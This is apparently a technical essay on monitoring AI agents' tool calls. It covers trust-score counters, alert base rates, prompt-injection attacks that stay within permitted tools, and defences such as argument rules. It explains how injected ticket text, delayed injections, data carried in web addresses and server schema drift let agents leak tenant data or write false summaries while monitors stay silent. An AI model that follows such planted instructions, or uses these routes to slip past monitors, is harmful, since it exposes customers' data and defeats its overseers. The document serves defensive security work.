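Since the record should hold both agents' identities, an operator could keep two counts for each agent, one of the events it caused directly and one of the events under its supervision. The first helps find the source of a problem, and the second helps find orchestrators that keep delegating to unreliable sub-agents. Adding the two together would count each delegated event twice.

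The default setting also needs a test. KYA sets `actor_agent_key` to the key of the agent at the point where KYA attaches to the software. This should be the orchestrator's key when the sub-agents run inside the orchestrator's loop, but presumably the sub-agent's key when each sub-agent runs in its own process with its own connection to KYA. An operator can check by sending a harmless forbidden call through the sub-agent and seeing which agent's trust falls.

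### Why the gates don't read the score

KYA's gates evaluate each action without using the 24-hour score, because Quadri wants to avoid a feedback loop. Refusals raise the score, so if a higher score made the gates stricter, a few model errors could lead to a refusal that makes the next one more likely. The support agent might eventually be unable to answer ordinary tickets.

Any attacker who can write a ticket could make the agent stop serving the customer by planting enough requests for forbidden tools.

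The drawback of this choice is that a high score doesn't restrict an agent by itself. Even at the cap of 50, an agent keeps its permissions until a person or another control intervenes. The "blocked" label doesn't appear to block anything automatically either.

The page for the *veldt-kya* package shows a function, `require_action`, that refuses a privileged action when the agent's trust is below a chosen minimum. The minimum in the example is 45, and the block needs no operator, according to a comment. One cross-tenant attempt or two out-of-scope attempts would be enough to trigger the block.

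This brings back the problem the separation was meant to prevent. KYA deducts a point when it detects an attack in the input, even if the agent refused to comply. Six obvious prompt injections would therefore lower a well-behaved agent's trust score from 50 to 44 and block it from the privileged action, unless the score recovered in the meantime.

A safer use would be to require human approval for the privileged action when trust is low, and to let ordinary work continue. The operator could also exclude attacks that the agent refused, since they are evidence about the attacker, not the agent.

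### Retries, spikes and rates

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) recommends tracking the share of denied calls that the agent retries. The paper presents this as one of several early indicators of an incident but doesn't test any of them.

The share of refusals that are followed by a retry could help separate persistent attempts from isolated mistakes, and it depends less on volume than a plain count does. If the model requests `delete_account` three times in one session and the runtime refuses each time, a retry follows two of the three refusals, so the share is two thirds.

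A retry can still be harmless. A model that replaces `read_files` with `read_file` after an error is doing what the designers intended. The measure should therefore count only repeat requests for the forbidden tool, not every later call. It could still miss an agent that rewords its request or tries another tool for the same purpose. The share of refusals followed by a retry is also unstable when there are few refusals, since after one refusal it can only be 0% or 100%.

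Sharma and Mehta suggest a three-sigma rule, which pages staff when a measure rises more than three standard deviations above its usual level. They apply it to two measures: calls that fit a tool's schema but break policy, and forbidden flows of data between tools. The call for tenant 23 fits the schema because 23 is a valid whole number, but it breaks policy because 23 is the wrong tenant.

A measure that follows a normal distribution will exceed the upper limit by chance in about 0.135% of checks. A company that checks two counters for each of 100 agents every hour makes 4,800 checks a day, so it should expect about six false alarms daily.

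Counts of rare events don't follow a bell curve, so a limit set three standard deviations above the average works less well for them. If out-of-scope attempts arrive independently at an average of 0.1 an hour, the limit is about 1.05. A single attempt in an hour never raises an alert, but two or more do, and that happens by chance in about 0.47% of hours, more than three times the rate expected under a bell curve. With an average of 70 attempts a day, the limit is about 95, so an attack on an average day would have to add 26 attempts to exceed it.

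Sharma and Mehta also recommend paging staff whenever a tool runs outside its declared scope. This rule suits the counter better because it doesn't require an average. If the runtime is supposed to refuse `delete_account` and the tool runs anyway, the permission check has failed, so one event is enough reason to investigate.

Dehghantanha proposes an out-of-role action rate:

OORAR = executed actions that the contract forbids / all executed actions.

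The contract specifies which actions and parameters a role allows, so it could forbid both `delete_account` and a `read_invoice` call for any tenant other than the bound one. That would combine the two counters into one rate. But the rate includes only actions that ran. If a runtime blocks 50 forbidden calls, KYA's counter rises by 50 and the out-of-role rate stays at zero.

The attempt count roughly indicates how often something tries to cross a boundary, and the out-of-role rate is the share of actions that cross it. If attempts are high and the rate is zero, the checks are probably holding. A rate above zero means the runtime allows something the contract forbids, and Dehghantanha notes that the cause may be drift or a badly written contract as well as an attack.

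For planned tests, Dehghantanha also defines an unsafe action rate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks policy at least once. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions in each of 100 scenarios, including one forbidden action in each of ten scenarios. The unsafe action rate is 10%, but the out-of-role rate is 0.5%. A report that gives one of these figures without defining it could make the same agent look dangerous or nearly safe.

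The survey suggests blocking a new release if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack, and gives 100 trials per type as an example. That is too few trials for such a small limit, because with a true rate of 5%, results from 100 trials vary by about two points by chance, so an unchanged agent would often fail.

Operators can also run drills to estimate how long it takes to contain an incident, which helps them check any alert threshold. If staff get an alert at the fourth cross-tenant read and each read succeeds, the agent has already read four sets of tenant 23's records before anyone starts to respond.

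### What KYA's tests measured

Quadri ran 1,200 adversarial probes from PyRIT and Garak, two open-source tools for attacking language models. KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 of them (89%). Many of the 132 misses came from prompt injections that developed over several turns.

A probe counted as detected if any of KYA's signals fired, including a check for known injection phrases in the input. KYA could therefore flag a probe even if the model ignored it and never called a tool, so the result isn't a detection rate for out-of-scope or cross-tenant attempts. The paper gives no separate result for either counter, so it's unclear from the test how many of the 1,068 detections depended on them.

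Flagged actions still went ahead, so an operator who needs to prevent harm should look at the share of probes that KYA blocked, while one who only wants to investigate later can use the combined share that it blocked or flagged. The paper makes this distinction clear. It also warns that the probes came mostly from published templates and the miss rate against new attacks is probably higher.

Quadri links the misses to a proof that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever cause a catastrophe. The proof rules out a perfect general filter, but it doesn't imply that a filter must miss 11% of this set. A better filter might catch many of the 132 missed cases.

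In another test, Garak attacked a fleet of 40 agents over 24 hours, and suspicious events clustered during the attacks. This suggests the signals respond to attacks. The test doesn't show how well they would distinguish an attack at an unknown time from ordinary mistakes, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for normal traffic.

The paper's main result is a simulated replay of the multi-agent attack, which Quadri rebuilt from the published description without running the original code. In the simulation, a compromised sub-agent misbehaved repeatedly, and the orchestrator lost trust from the first event. It became "risky" at the 4th out-of-scope attempt and "blocked" at the 12th, while cross-tenant attempts triggered the same labels at the 1st and 3rd.

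These numbers follow from subtracting 3 or 15 from 50. The replay is useful evidence that KYA assigns a sub-agent's event to the orchestrator, but the crossing points don't measure how well KYA detects the attack. They hold only if each malicious step produces an event. If the compromised sub-agent used only permitted tools and the correct tenant, neither counter would rise.

With only KYA's runtime debit switched on, the orchestrator becomes risky at the fourth out-of-scope event. Adding a premium that raises an orchestrator's static score when it delegates to risky agents doesn't change this result, although Quadri also claims that KYA needs both mechanisms to attribute the attack. The premium may still help an operator spot a risky arrangement before it runs.

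Two smaller checks support the attribution rule. When the same orchestrator delegated to clean agents, KYA raised no false alarm. In scenarios built to hide a sub-agent's misbehaviour from the orchestrator's record, KYA counted the misbehaviour against the orchestrator every time. When Quadri switched the rule off, the evasion worked. The paper doesn't give the number of scenarios.

### How many alerts are real

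Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For example, if a company's agents make a million calls a day and 20 are attacks, a monitor that flags half of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless calls will raise about 10 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones each day.

| | Calls a day | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 999,980 | About 1,000 |
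| All calls | 1,000,000 | About 1,010 |

Only about 1% of the alerts correspond to attacks. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time people, to find ten attacks. The other ten attacks produce no alert.

In general, if *a* is the share of calls that are attacks, *p* the share of attacks that the monitor detects and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

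*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Detecting all 20 attacks would raise this share to only about 2%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would raise it to 50%, even if the monitor still missed half the attacks. When attacks are this rare, an operator usually gains more from reducing false alarms than from adding another detector.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% may also be optimistic for a raw counter. At o3's rate in *MCP-Bench*, a million calls would contain 7,000 wrong tool names. Finding people with time to review them would be harder than storing them. A million calls a day is about 12 a second, and Quadri measured about 1,800 operations a second on one database.

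Separating the reason codes is an easy improvement. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 false alarms come from invented tool names, and 8 of the 10 detected attacks involve real tools from other agents. Paging staff only for the real tools would leave 58 alerts, of which 8, or 14%, are attacks. The company would lose two detections, but one person could handle the remaining alerts in about five hours.

Requiring two separate signals could help even more. If two monitors each detected half of the attacks, had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and made independent errors, both would fire on about 5 attacks and 1 harmless call a day. But their errors are rarely independent. An outdated permission file, for instance, could cause both a role refusal and an out-of-scope attempt on the same harmless call.

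For the support agent, the thresholds could depend on what each event most likely means.

| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tool outside the permitted list runs | Page staff at once | The permission check has failed |
| The runtime refuses `delete_account`, and the name appeared in a ticket that the model had read | Page staff at the first attempt | Injection is the likely explanation |
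| A call names tenant 23 while the session is for tenant 17 | Pause and ask the employee, then page staff if the answer is no | An honest comparison produces the same call |
| The model invents a tool name | Add it to a daily chart for each model | Most cases are probably mistakes |
| The monitor doesn't count a test call | Page staff at once | A count of zero is no longer reliable |

These thresholds are untested starting points. Before using them to page anyone, the operator could apply them to a few weeks of stored logs, count the alerts and check a sample by hand. This would also show whether KYA's scores or the plain counts rank the worrying sessions higher.

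## Attacks that use only permitted tools

No alert threshold can catch an attack that neither counter records. If the hidden paragraph in tenant 17's ticket leads the agent to misuse `send_reply` for tenant 17, the call uses a permitted tool and the correct tenant, so neither count increases.

### What has to happen before a counter rises

Consider only the attacks in which the model goes along with the attacker. A counter rises if the attack takes the agent out of scope, meaning that it involves a call to an unlisted tool or a call for a tenant other than the bound one. The model must also be able to write that call, and the call must pass the point where the runtime counts. The share of attacks detected is therefore

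detected = *o* · *x* · *m*,

where *o* is the share of attacks that go out of scope, *x* the share of those in which the model can express the out-of-scope call, and *m* the share of expressed calls that reach the monitor. The formula assumes that the check itself makes no mistakes.

Suppose that *o* is 60%, *x* is 80% and *m* is 75%. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 attacks, the counters detect 36.

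| What happens | Attacks | Counted | Can it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack stays on the list and in the tenant | 40 | No | Yes |
| The model can't write the out-of-scope call | 12 | No | Not through that call |
| The call bypasses the monitor | 12 | No | Yes |
| The call reaches the monitor | 36 | Yes | Only if the runtime lets it run |

In 12 of the 64 undetected attacks, the call was never made, so it did no damage, although the attacker may still get something out of the model in another way. The other 52 can do harm without changing either counter.

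Now suppose the operator restricts the model's output to listed tools and removes most tenant arguments, so that *x* drops to 20%. The counters then detect only 9 attacks, and the number that can do harm undetected falls from 52 to 43. The detection rate is a poor measure of safety because it drops sharply here even though the system is safer.

Improving *x* or *m* can never raise detection above *o*, which is 60% with these numbers and zero for an attack that stays in scope. Attackers also choose *o*, so it isn't fixed. An attacker who knows that the runtime counts requests for `delete_account` has good reason to look for a way to do damage with `send_reply` instead.

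### A harmful argument, or a harmful sequence

The simplest attack that stays in scope changes an argument in a permitted tool call. The hidden paragraph could tell the agent to send tenant 17's latest invoice to an outside address. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence*. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and injected text supplies a different account. The tool and the amount still match the user's request. A list of permitted tools records that the agent may use the payment tool but doesn't specify whom it may pay.

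Li and colleagues also measured what happens when a system checks tools but not sensitive arguments. They removed the argument checks from their own defence and left its other checks in place. On a benchmark that mixes injected tool results with poisoned memory, attacks on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B then succeeded 24.0% of the time, up from 5.1%.

In other attacks, every argument is ordinary too. Suppose a contractor at tenant 17 may open tickets but has no right to see invoices. The contractor writes in a ticket that the reply must include the last three invoices "for verification". The agent calls `read_invoice` for tenant 17, then calls `send_reply` to send the invoices to the contractor. An employee might routinely make either call. The harm comes from the flow of data between them, which a check that examines each call separately cannot represent.

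Commercial tools also have this gap. Microsoft stated in April 2026 that its Agent Governance Toolkit, the enforcement software that Toyoda and colleagues tested, "does not yet correlate sequences of individually-allowed calls" that may together form a malicious workflow. The company listed policies for whole workflows as planned work.

An attacker can spread the sequence over a long time. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used prompt injection benchmark, describes an injection that tells the agent to wait until the user gives it a task with the right tools. This would defeat even a permitted list that the runtime narrows for each task. While the employee wants only a summary, the list excludes `send_reply` and the agent does nothing unusual. Ten minutes later the employee asks for a reply, the runtime adds the tool, and the attacker's paragraph is still in the agent's context.

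### General-purpose tools

The more each permitted tool can do, the less a reader can infer about an agent's behaviour from the list of permitted tools. In the earlier `crm_request` example, one entry covered both reading an account and deleting it. Web tools have a similar problem that is easier to overlook. Suppose the operator adds `fetch_page` so that the agent can look up parcel deliveries. The tool can also send data, despite its name, because a web address can contain data. If the agent fetches a page on the attacker's site with the invoice total in the address, the attacker's server receives the total.

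Coding agents are an extreme case because they usually need to run commands. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes an automated method for finding successful injections and tests it on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, with a filter that limits the agent's tools. The filter stopped many attacks and barely affected the agent's ordinary work. The method still completed five of its injection tasks, compared with three for a simpler attack method, and the paper describes the filter as a partial fix. The remaining attacks likely succeed because the agent needs a shell to fix software, so the filter has to allow one, and an attacker can do most of what they want with a shell.

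### Tools that change after the model has written the call

The permitted list also depends on each tool name keeping its meaning. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how that meaning can change even when the call stays the same. An MCP request contains the tool's name and arguments but doesn't identify the version of the server whose description the model read. If the operator replaces the server during the few minutes a person takes to approve the call, the approved text goes to different code. Kim and Kang call this schema-epoch drift.

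In GitHub's MCP server, for example, versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a `create_repository` call that contains only a name. Without the `private` field, version 1.4.0 requests a private repository and version 1.3.0 requests a public one. A model given the 1.4.0 tool description can correctly omit the field, but if the operator rolls the server back to 1.3.0 before the call runs, the new repository will be public. Kim and Kang confirmed both behaviours in the released software, using a local recorder to avoid creating real repositories.

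A further test covered the whole path, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted OpenAI model, and an invented tool. The model wrote each call based on one description of the tool, and the tool's default changed while the call waited for permission. All 12 calls held this way took effect under the new default.

The fingerprint in the dispatch check should catch the GitHub case if the runtime compares fingerprints immediately before the call. It would miss a change in the behavior of DBHub, a database tool server, because the tool's description stayed the same. Version 0.22.2 modified a database that was supposed to be read-only, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five runs.

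Another of Kim and Kang's cases is relevant to the tenant counter. An agent using OpenClaw requested a list of tasks in an empty session. After a reconnection, the same request reached a different session and returned a task from it in all three runs. Something similar could happen to the support agent if a reconnection sent `search_tickets` for tenant 17 to a server still set up for tenant 23. The check would pass because the call and the session record would both list tenant 17, and the request would reach the wrong server only after the check.

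Ordinary maintenance can cause all of this, but someone who controls deployment or routing could also cause it deliberately, for example by taking the newer servers offline while a call waits for approval. Someone who submits a support ticket normally has no such control, so this attack is a greater concern with insiders and compromised infrastructure than with prompt injection.

### Correct calls to a faulty server

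Sometimes the tool server returns the wrong customer's data even though the agent did everything right. The simplest cause is a missing tenant filter in one tool's database query. Baig and colleagues note that the number of places where a developer can forget the filter grows with the number of tools times the number of tables. With 40 tools and 25 tables, there are up to 1,000 such places. A query without the filter returns other tenants' rows and produces no error.

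The call names the bound tenant, so the tenant counter stays at zero. Anyone at tenant 17 who asks an innocent question may receive tenant 23's records, even if no attacker has influenced the model. Document search can fail in the same way. Dehghantanha compares this failure to an old class of web flaw in which a site returns any record whose identifier the visitor supplies, without checking who is asking.

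Other attacks need no harmful call. *AgentDojo* describes a user who asks for a hotel recommendation, where one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model always choose that hotel. On the support desk, the hidden paragraph could lead the model to report that a manager has already approved the refund. The agent reads the tickets, as requested, and writes a false summary. The employee then pays the refund by hand.

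### Four cases from 2025

Three public demonstrations and one real exposure are actual examples of these routes. The judgements about the counters are inferences from how the incidents worked.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's MCP server. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained instructions that led the agent to copy information from the user's private repositories into a pull request on the public one. The agent had permission to read repositories and to open pull requests, so the out-of-scope counter would have stayed at zero. The tenant counter probably would have too, since all the repositories belonged to the same user.

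The tenant counter can detect only access that crosses the tenant boundary the operator has defined. If the operator had bound the session to the public repository and counted calls that named any other repository, the counter would have recorded the read of the private repository as a mismatch.

General Analysis, another security company, demonstrated an attack on a Supabase database that closely resembles the support agent's case. The attacker put instructions in a support ticket. When a developer later asked a coding assistant to show the latest tickets, the assistant used its database tool to read a table of secret tokens and write them into the ticket's thread, where the attacker could see them. The assistant used one general-purpose tool for both the reading and the writing, and neither counter would have increased.

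Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, which Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the email could enter the model's context along with internal documents, and the answer could include an image whose web address contained text from those documents. Loading the image sent the text out without a click. The data left through the answer and the software that displayed it, so there would have been no tool call for a monitor to record.

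Asana, which makes project-management software, disclosed in June 2025 that a bug in its MCP server could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. The bug did not involve prompt injection. If the affected users' agents made ordinary requests for their own organisation's data, both counters would have stayed at zero while data crossed a tenant boundary.

| Case | Route | Out-of-scope counter | Tenant counter |
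|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A permitted read followed by a permitted write | Zero | Zero, unless each repository counts as a tenant |
| Supabase | A general-purpose database tool | Zero | Zero |
| EchoLeak | The model's answer | Zero | Zero |
| Asana | A fault in the server | Zero | Zero |

Four well-publicised cases can't show how common such attacks are, because researchers tend to publish attacks that get past existing controls. An injection that only produced a refused call to `delete_account` would probably get little attention.

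### How often benchmark attacks need no extra tool

The *AgentDojo* benchmark pairs 97 user tasks with attacks to make 629 test cases across four sets of tools. One defence it tests is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools the task requires, and the agent gets only those. With GPT-4o, the filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. *AgentDojo* also reports that in 17% of the cases, the tools required for the task are enough to carry out the attack, so no filter on tools could prevent it.

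Li and colleagues later sorted the same 629 cases by comparing the tool calls that each task and each attack require.

| Set of tools | Task's own tools are enough | Attack needs another tool | No comparable tool call | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 42 | 102 | 0 | 144 |
| Slack | 19 | 86 | 0 | 105 |
| Workspace | 18 | 222 | 0 | 240 |
| Travel | 6 | 114 | 20 | 140 |
| Total | 85 | 524 | 20 | 629 |

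In 85 cases (13.5%), the attack needs only the task's own tools. Adding the 20 cases without a comparable tool call gives 16.7%, so the older figure of 17% may have included them. The differences between the sets matter more than this discrepancy. The share is 4% in travel but 29% in banking, presumably because many legitimate banking tasks and many of the attacks involve a payment.

An out-of-scope counter could detect the other 80-odd per cent only if the permitted list were cut down to the tools of a single task. The support agent has one list for all its work, as in KYA. The undefended agents in *AgentDojo* likewise have all the tools in their set, including the ones that the attacks use, so a counter based on that full list would record nothing in any of the successful attacks. For the same 629 cases, *o* is therefore above 80 per cent with a perfect list for each task and zero with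 a list as broad as the agent's toolset.

An attack that succeeds despite the tool filter must have reached its goal using only tools on the filter's narrow allowlist. A counter that used the same list would therefore have missed the harmful step in every such attack. Li and colleagues ran the filter on four benchmarks with the model Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Success with no defence | Success with tool filter | Share that survives |
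|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, instructions in tool results | 21.2% | 1.5% | 7% |
| MCPTox, instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 10.1% | 27% |
| ASB, tool results and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 15.2% | 38% |
| AgentLAB, long attacks over many steps | 76.3% | 40.4% | 53% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. It is a rough guide because the filter changes how the agent works and some attacks may fail for other reasons. Still, a narrow list appears to do far better on AgentDojo than on attacks that unfold slowly. In AgentLAB, the attacker spreads a plausible story across search results, emails, calendar entries and files, and the agent reaches the harmful step only after several legitimate ones. An operator who judged a permitted list by AgentDojo alone would overestimate how well it protects against such attacks.

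These results come from a team comparing rival defences with its own, which did better than the filter on all four benchmarks. Other published results point in the same direction, at least for AgentDojo. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) cites runs with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in which the filter reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%. About 14% of the original successes remained, close to the share of cases that need no extra tool. That may be a coincidence, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that the filter is noticeably weaker when the attack reuses the task's own tools.

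The two sources report different effects of the filter on ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 69.7% of these tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. With Qwen3-max, completion fell from 66.3% to 48.3% when the filter was used. A narrow list of permitted tools that suits one model may therefore make another much less useful.

Li and colleagues also report a test in which checks on tool names appear to do much worse. Of 285 unauthorised calls, a check of the tool alone refused 31, or 11%. However, the researchers had added two kinds of violation to the calls that the agent actually proposed, namely using a permission at the wrong stage of a task and using it again after it had run out. Checks for these two faults account for 226 of the refusals. Without those 226 calls, the tool check would have refused 31 of 59, or 53%. Both percentages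 reflect how the researchers put the set together more than they reflect attacks in the wild.

Another reason to treat all these shares as optimistic is that the attackers in a fixed benchmark don't react to the defence. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote each injection after seeing only whether earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, had stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but after six rounds of rewriting, 28.0% of the attacks succeeded.

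Rewriting an injection changes its wording but not the attacker's goal, so *AutoDojo* doesn't measure how often an attacker facing a strict permitted list would switch from a goal that needs `delete_account` to one that `send_reply` could serve. That switch is what would lower *o*, and it takes no special skill.

### Requests that an honest user might also make

Baig and colleagues describe distinguishing the business pretext in their trials from a legitimate comparison as "an authority question, not a detection problem". More generally, if an honest session and an attacked one can produce the same call, a monitor that receives only the call must either allow both or refuse both.

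The argument is easy to make exact. Let *A*(*z*) be the probability that an attack produces the observation *z*, and *H*(*z*) the probability that honest work does. Whatever rule the monitor follows,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |*A*(*z*) − *H*(*z*)|,

with the sum taken over everything the monitor might observe. If the two distributions are identical, the right-hand side is zero, and the monitor flags attacks exactly as often as it flags honest work.

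The result depends on what *z* includes. If the monitor receives only the tool and the tenant, honest replies and the misdirected reply both appear as `send_reply` for tenant 17, and the limit is zero. Suppose the monitor also receives the address, and every attack uses an address new to the system while only 2% of honest replies do. The limit then rises to 98 percentage points.

A high limit is not enough to make an alarm useful when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a million calls a day, flagging 2% of legitimate calls would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day.

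In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much the user left open, which offers a way to test the argument. Some requests specify everything, such as changing an address to one given in the message. Others name the action but leave a detail to outside content, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The most open requests leave the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address. A line that an attacker adds to that list looks like all the other lines.

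Attacks did succeed more often on the open tasks. These are the success rates of the benchmark's standard attack on agents without a defence.

| Model | Everything specified | A detail left open | The action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 63.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2% | 54.6% | 83.3% |

When the user had left the action open, between 46% and 54% of the rewritten attacks on GPT-4o mini got past three filters that look for suspicious text. Ma and colleagues explain that in these tasks the injection no longer has to look like an instruction and can pass as ordinary data.

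But three other defences kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task, including the most open. These defences restrict what the agent may do, based on the user's request or on where a value came from, instead of detecting malicious text. This seems at first to refute the argument, since most of the supposedly indistinguishable attacks failed.

It's only a partial refutation. On many of the open tasks, two of the three defences allowed the agent only read tools. They blocked the attacker's line on the to-do list by refusing to act on the list, so they would also block an honest line that called for a payment. This fits the argument that a monitor that can't tell the two lines apart must either allow both or block both. One of the three defences reduced completion of ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the other two reduced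 it by at most 7. These figures are averages over all the tasks, so completion may have fallen further on honest requests that leave the action open.

A blanket rule against acting on outside content wouldn't work either. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page, and the agent has to follow them to log in. An attacker trying to get the agent to enter a code would write much the same email.

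Checking where a value came from can miss an attack when the user has supplied the harmful value. Li and colleagues tested their checks on 285 unauthorised calls, and five got past all of them. All five came from one banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". The checks correctly confirmed that the number came from the user. Li and colleagues accept this as a basic limit of their approach.

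Even then, the two cases differ because one landlord is real and the other isn't. A phone call to the landlord on a number from the old lease would settle it. The monitor can't tell which landlord is real, and neither can a user who has believed a forged letter, so that user would sincerely confirm the payment if asked. Asking the employee who uses the support agent works better, as long as the ticket hasn't influenced the employee too.

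## Signals that cover part of what the two counters miss

The misdirected reply differs from a legitimate one in its recipient, the data it carries and what prompted it. A monitor can use these differences if it checks more than the tool name and tenant number. It can also check the call's arguments, the session's earlier calls, the origin of each value, and the user's task, listed here from least to most context needed.

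### Rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, attach conditions to each permitted tool. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Prohibitions take effect first, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For answering one refund ticket, the support agent's policy might be:

```
allow search_tickets  when tenant_id == 17
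allow read_invoice    when tenant_id == 17 and invoice_id == "5120"
allow send_reply      when to == "accounts@tenant17.example"
```

The reply to a stranger's address fails the last rule, although its tool and tenant are both correct.

An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside data. As the agent learns more, the LLM may propose a new policy *P*′ to replace the current policy *P*. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then tests whether

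*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. If the test holds, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise it allows something new and needs approval. If the hidden paragraph persuades the LLM to add the stranger's address, the solver reports an expansion, and a person can refuse it.

In Progent's own evaluation, 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the protected agent, compared with 39.9% against an unprotected one. On ASB, the rates were 3.9% and 70.3%. The agent's ordinary work changed little in either case. The evaluation excluded two AgentDojo attacks that make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel to another, because Progent doesn't address attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires.

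The researchers approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the 1.0% depended on the LLM writing sensible policies despite the injected text and doesn't measure the protection the solver offers. Attack success was 2.5% when they kept the first policy throughout and zero when a careful person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewing might be manageable.

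*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected text in a tool result could cause an update to loosen the rules. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on this weakness, including one that used text requesting whatever permissions the attack needed. Attack success rose only slightly, even with automatic approval.

*AutoDojo* also provides an outside test of Progent, which was one of three restrictive defences that kept the success rate of the rewritten attacks at or below 11%. The attacker practised against a different helper model from the one in the final test, so Ma and colleagues treat the measured success rates as a lower bound on what a better-prepared attacker could achieve.

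Argument rules also interfere with legitimate work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* measures this interference on 76 AgentDojo tasks. For each task, an LLM writes a plan from the user's request and the tool catalogue, and ordinary code checks the agent's calls against the plan.

| What the plan restricts | Attacks that succeed | Honest tasks with a flagged call | Honest tasks with a blocked call |
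|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None | None |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments, with local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and the order of steps | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The flagged calls in the third column include the blocked ones. The argument rules more than halved the number of successful attacks that remained, but they doubled the share of honest tasks with a flag. The rules were limited partly because 61% of plan steps didn't specify the arguments. For example, the step "Answer the customer's question" doesn't give an invoice number.

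The exemption for local reads covers tools that only look up the user's own data. It did not weaken security in this test because the harm came later, when the agent wrote or sent something. Exempting a tool that fetches web pages did raise attack success, from 2.0% to 5.8% under the strictest plan, because an agent can send data out in a web address. On the support desk, exempting `read_invoice` from the tenant check would be a mistake, since reading tenant 23's invoices is already a breach.

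These figures come from replaying old logs of a 2024 model, on the assumption that an agent whose call is flagged doesn't find another route. The study didn't test attackers who knew the defence. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent never followed the injected text in 20 runs, even without a defence, so the table describes an agent that is easier to manipulate than many now in use.

### Rules that need facts from the business

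The address in a call may look ordinary but belong to nobody at tenant 17, and the runtime needs the customer's contact records to check this. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that can take such facts into account. They are written in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to prove properties of code. Before each decision, the system retrieves facts from the business database, such as who owns an order and whether the customer has confirmed this exact change. A claim in a ticket that the customer has already agreed doesn't count as confirmation.

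LEANGUARD allows a call if and only if

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no relevant check fails to run).

A policy for `send_reply` could require that the recipient appears in tenant 17's contact record. It could also require that the employee has confirmed any attachment on a screen the model can't control. Policies can also depend on the agent's earlier actions, for example by allowing it to change an order only after looking it up.

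The builders tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on a set of prompt injection attacks called DTap. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time with the guard and 57.9% without it. For indirect attacks, the rates were 3.8% and 22.3%. But the guard also reduced success on honest tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had read-only permission, so honest tasks that required a change failed too. In telecom, where the honest tasks needed no changes, the guard didn't reduce success.

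LEANGUARD was tested with a policy that allows changes on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. Task success was 70.9% when LEANGUARD's feedback identified the rule the agent had broken and 72.7% without the guard, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, while guarded agents made none. The zero follows from the design, because the same policy blocks the calls and defines which ones are forbidden.

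An LLM judge found breaches of the benchmark's written policy in 9.7% of unguarded sessions and 6.5% of guarded ones. Some of the remaining cases may be the judge's mistakes, but the formal rules also leave out parts of the written policy.

The benchmark also gives a rough idea of what an ownership check would record when nobody is attacking. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped, 268 involved a record that the customer didn't own. Small models make more of these mistakes than the models most companies use, so the number isn't a forecast for a live system.

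Somebody still has to write the rules. *ActGov* (2026) has an LLM draft them and separates permission for a task from permission for each argument, so a policy can allow `send_reply` but refuse a particular recipient. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies those checks in advance, but both approaches can still reliably enforce a bad rule.

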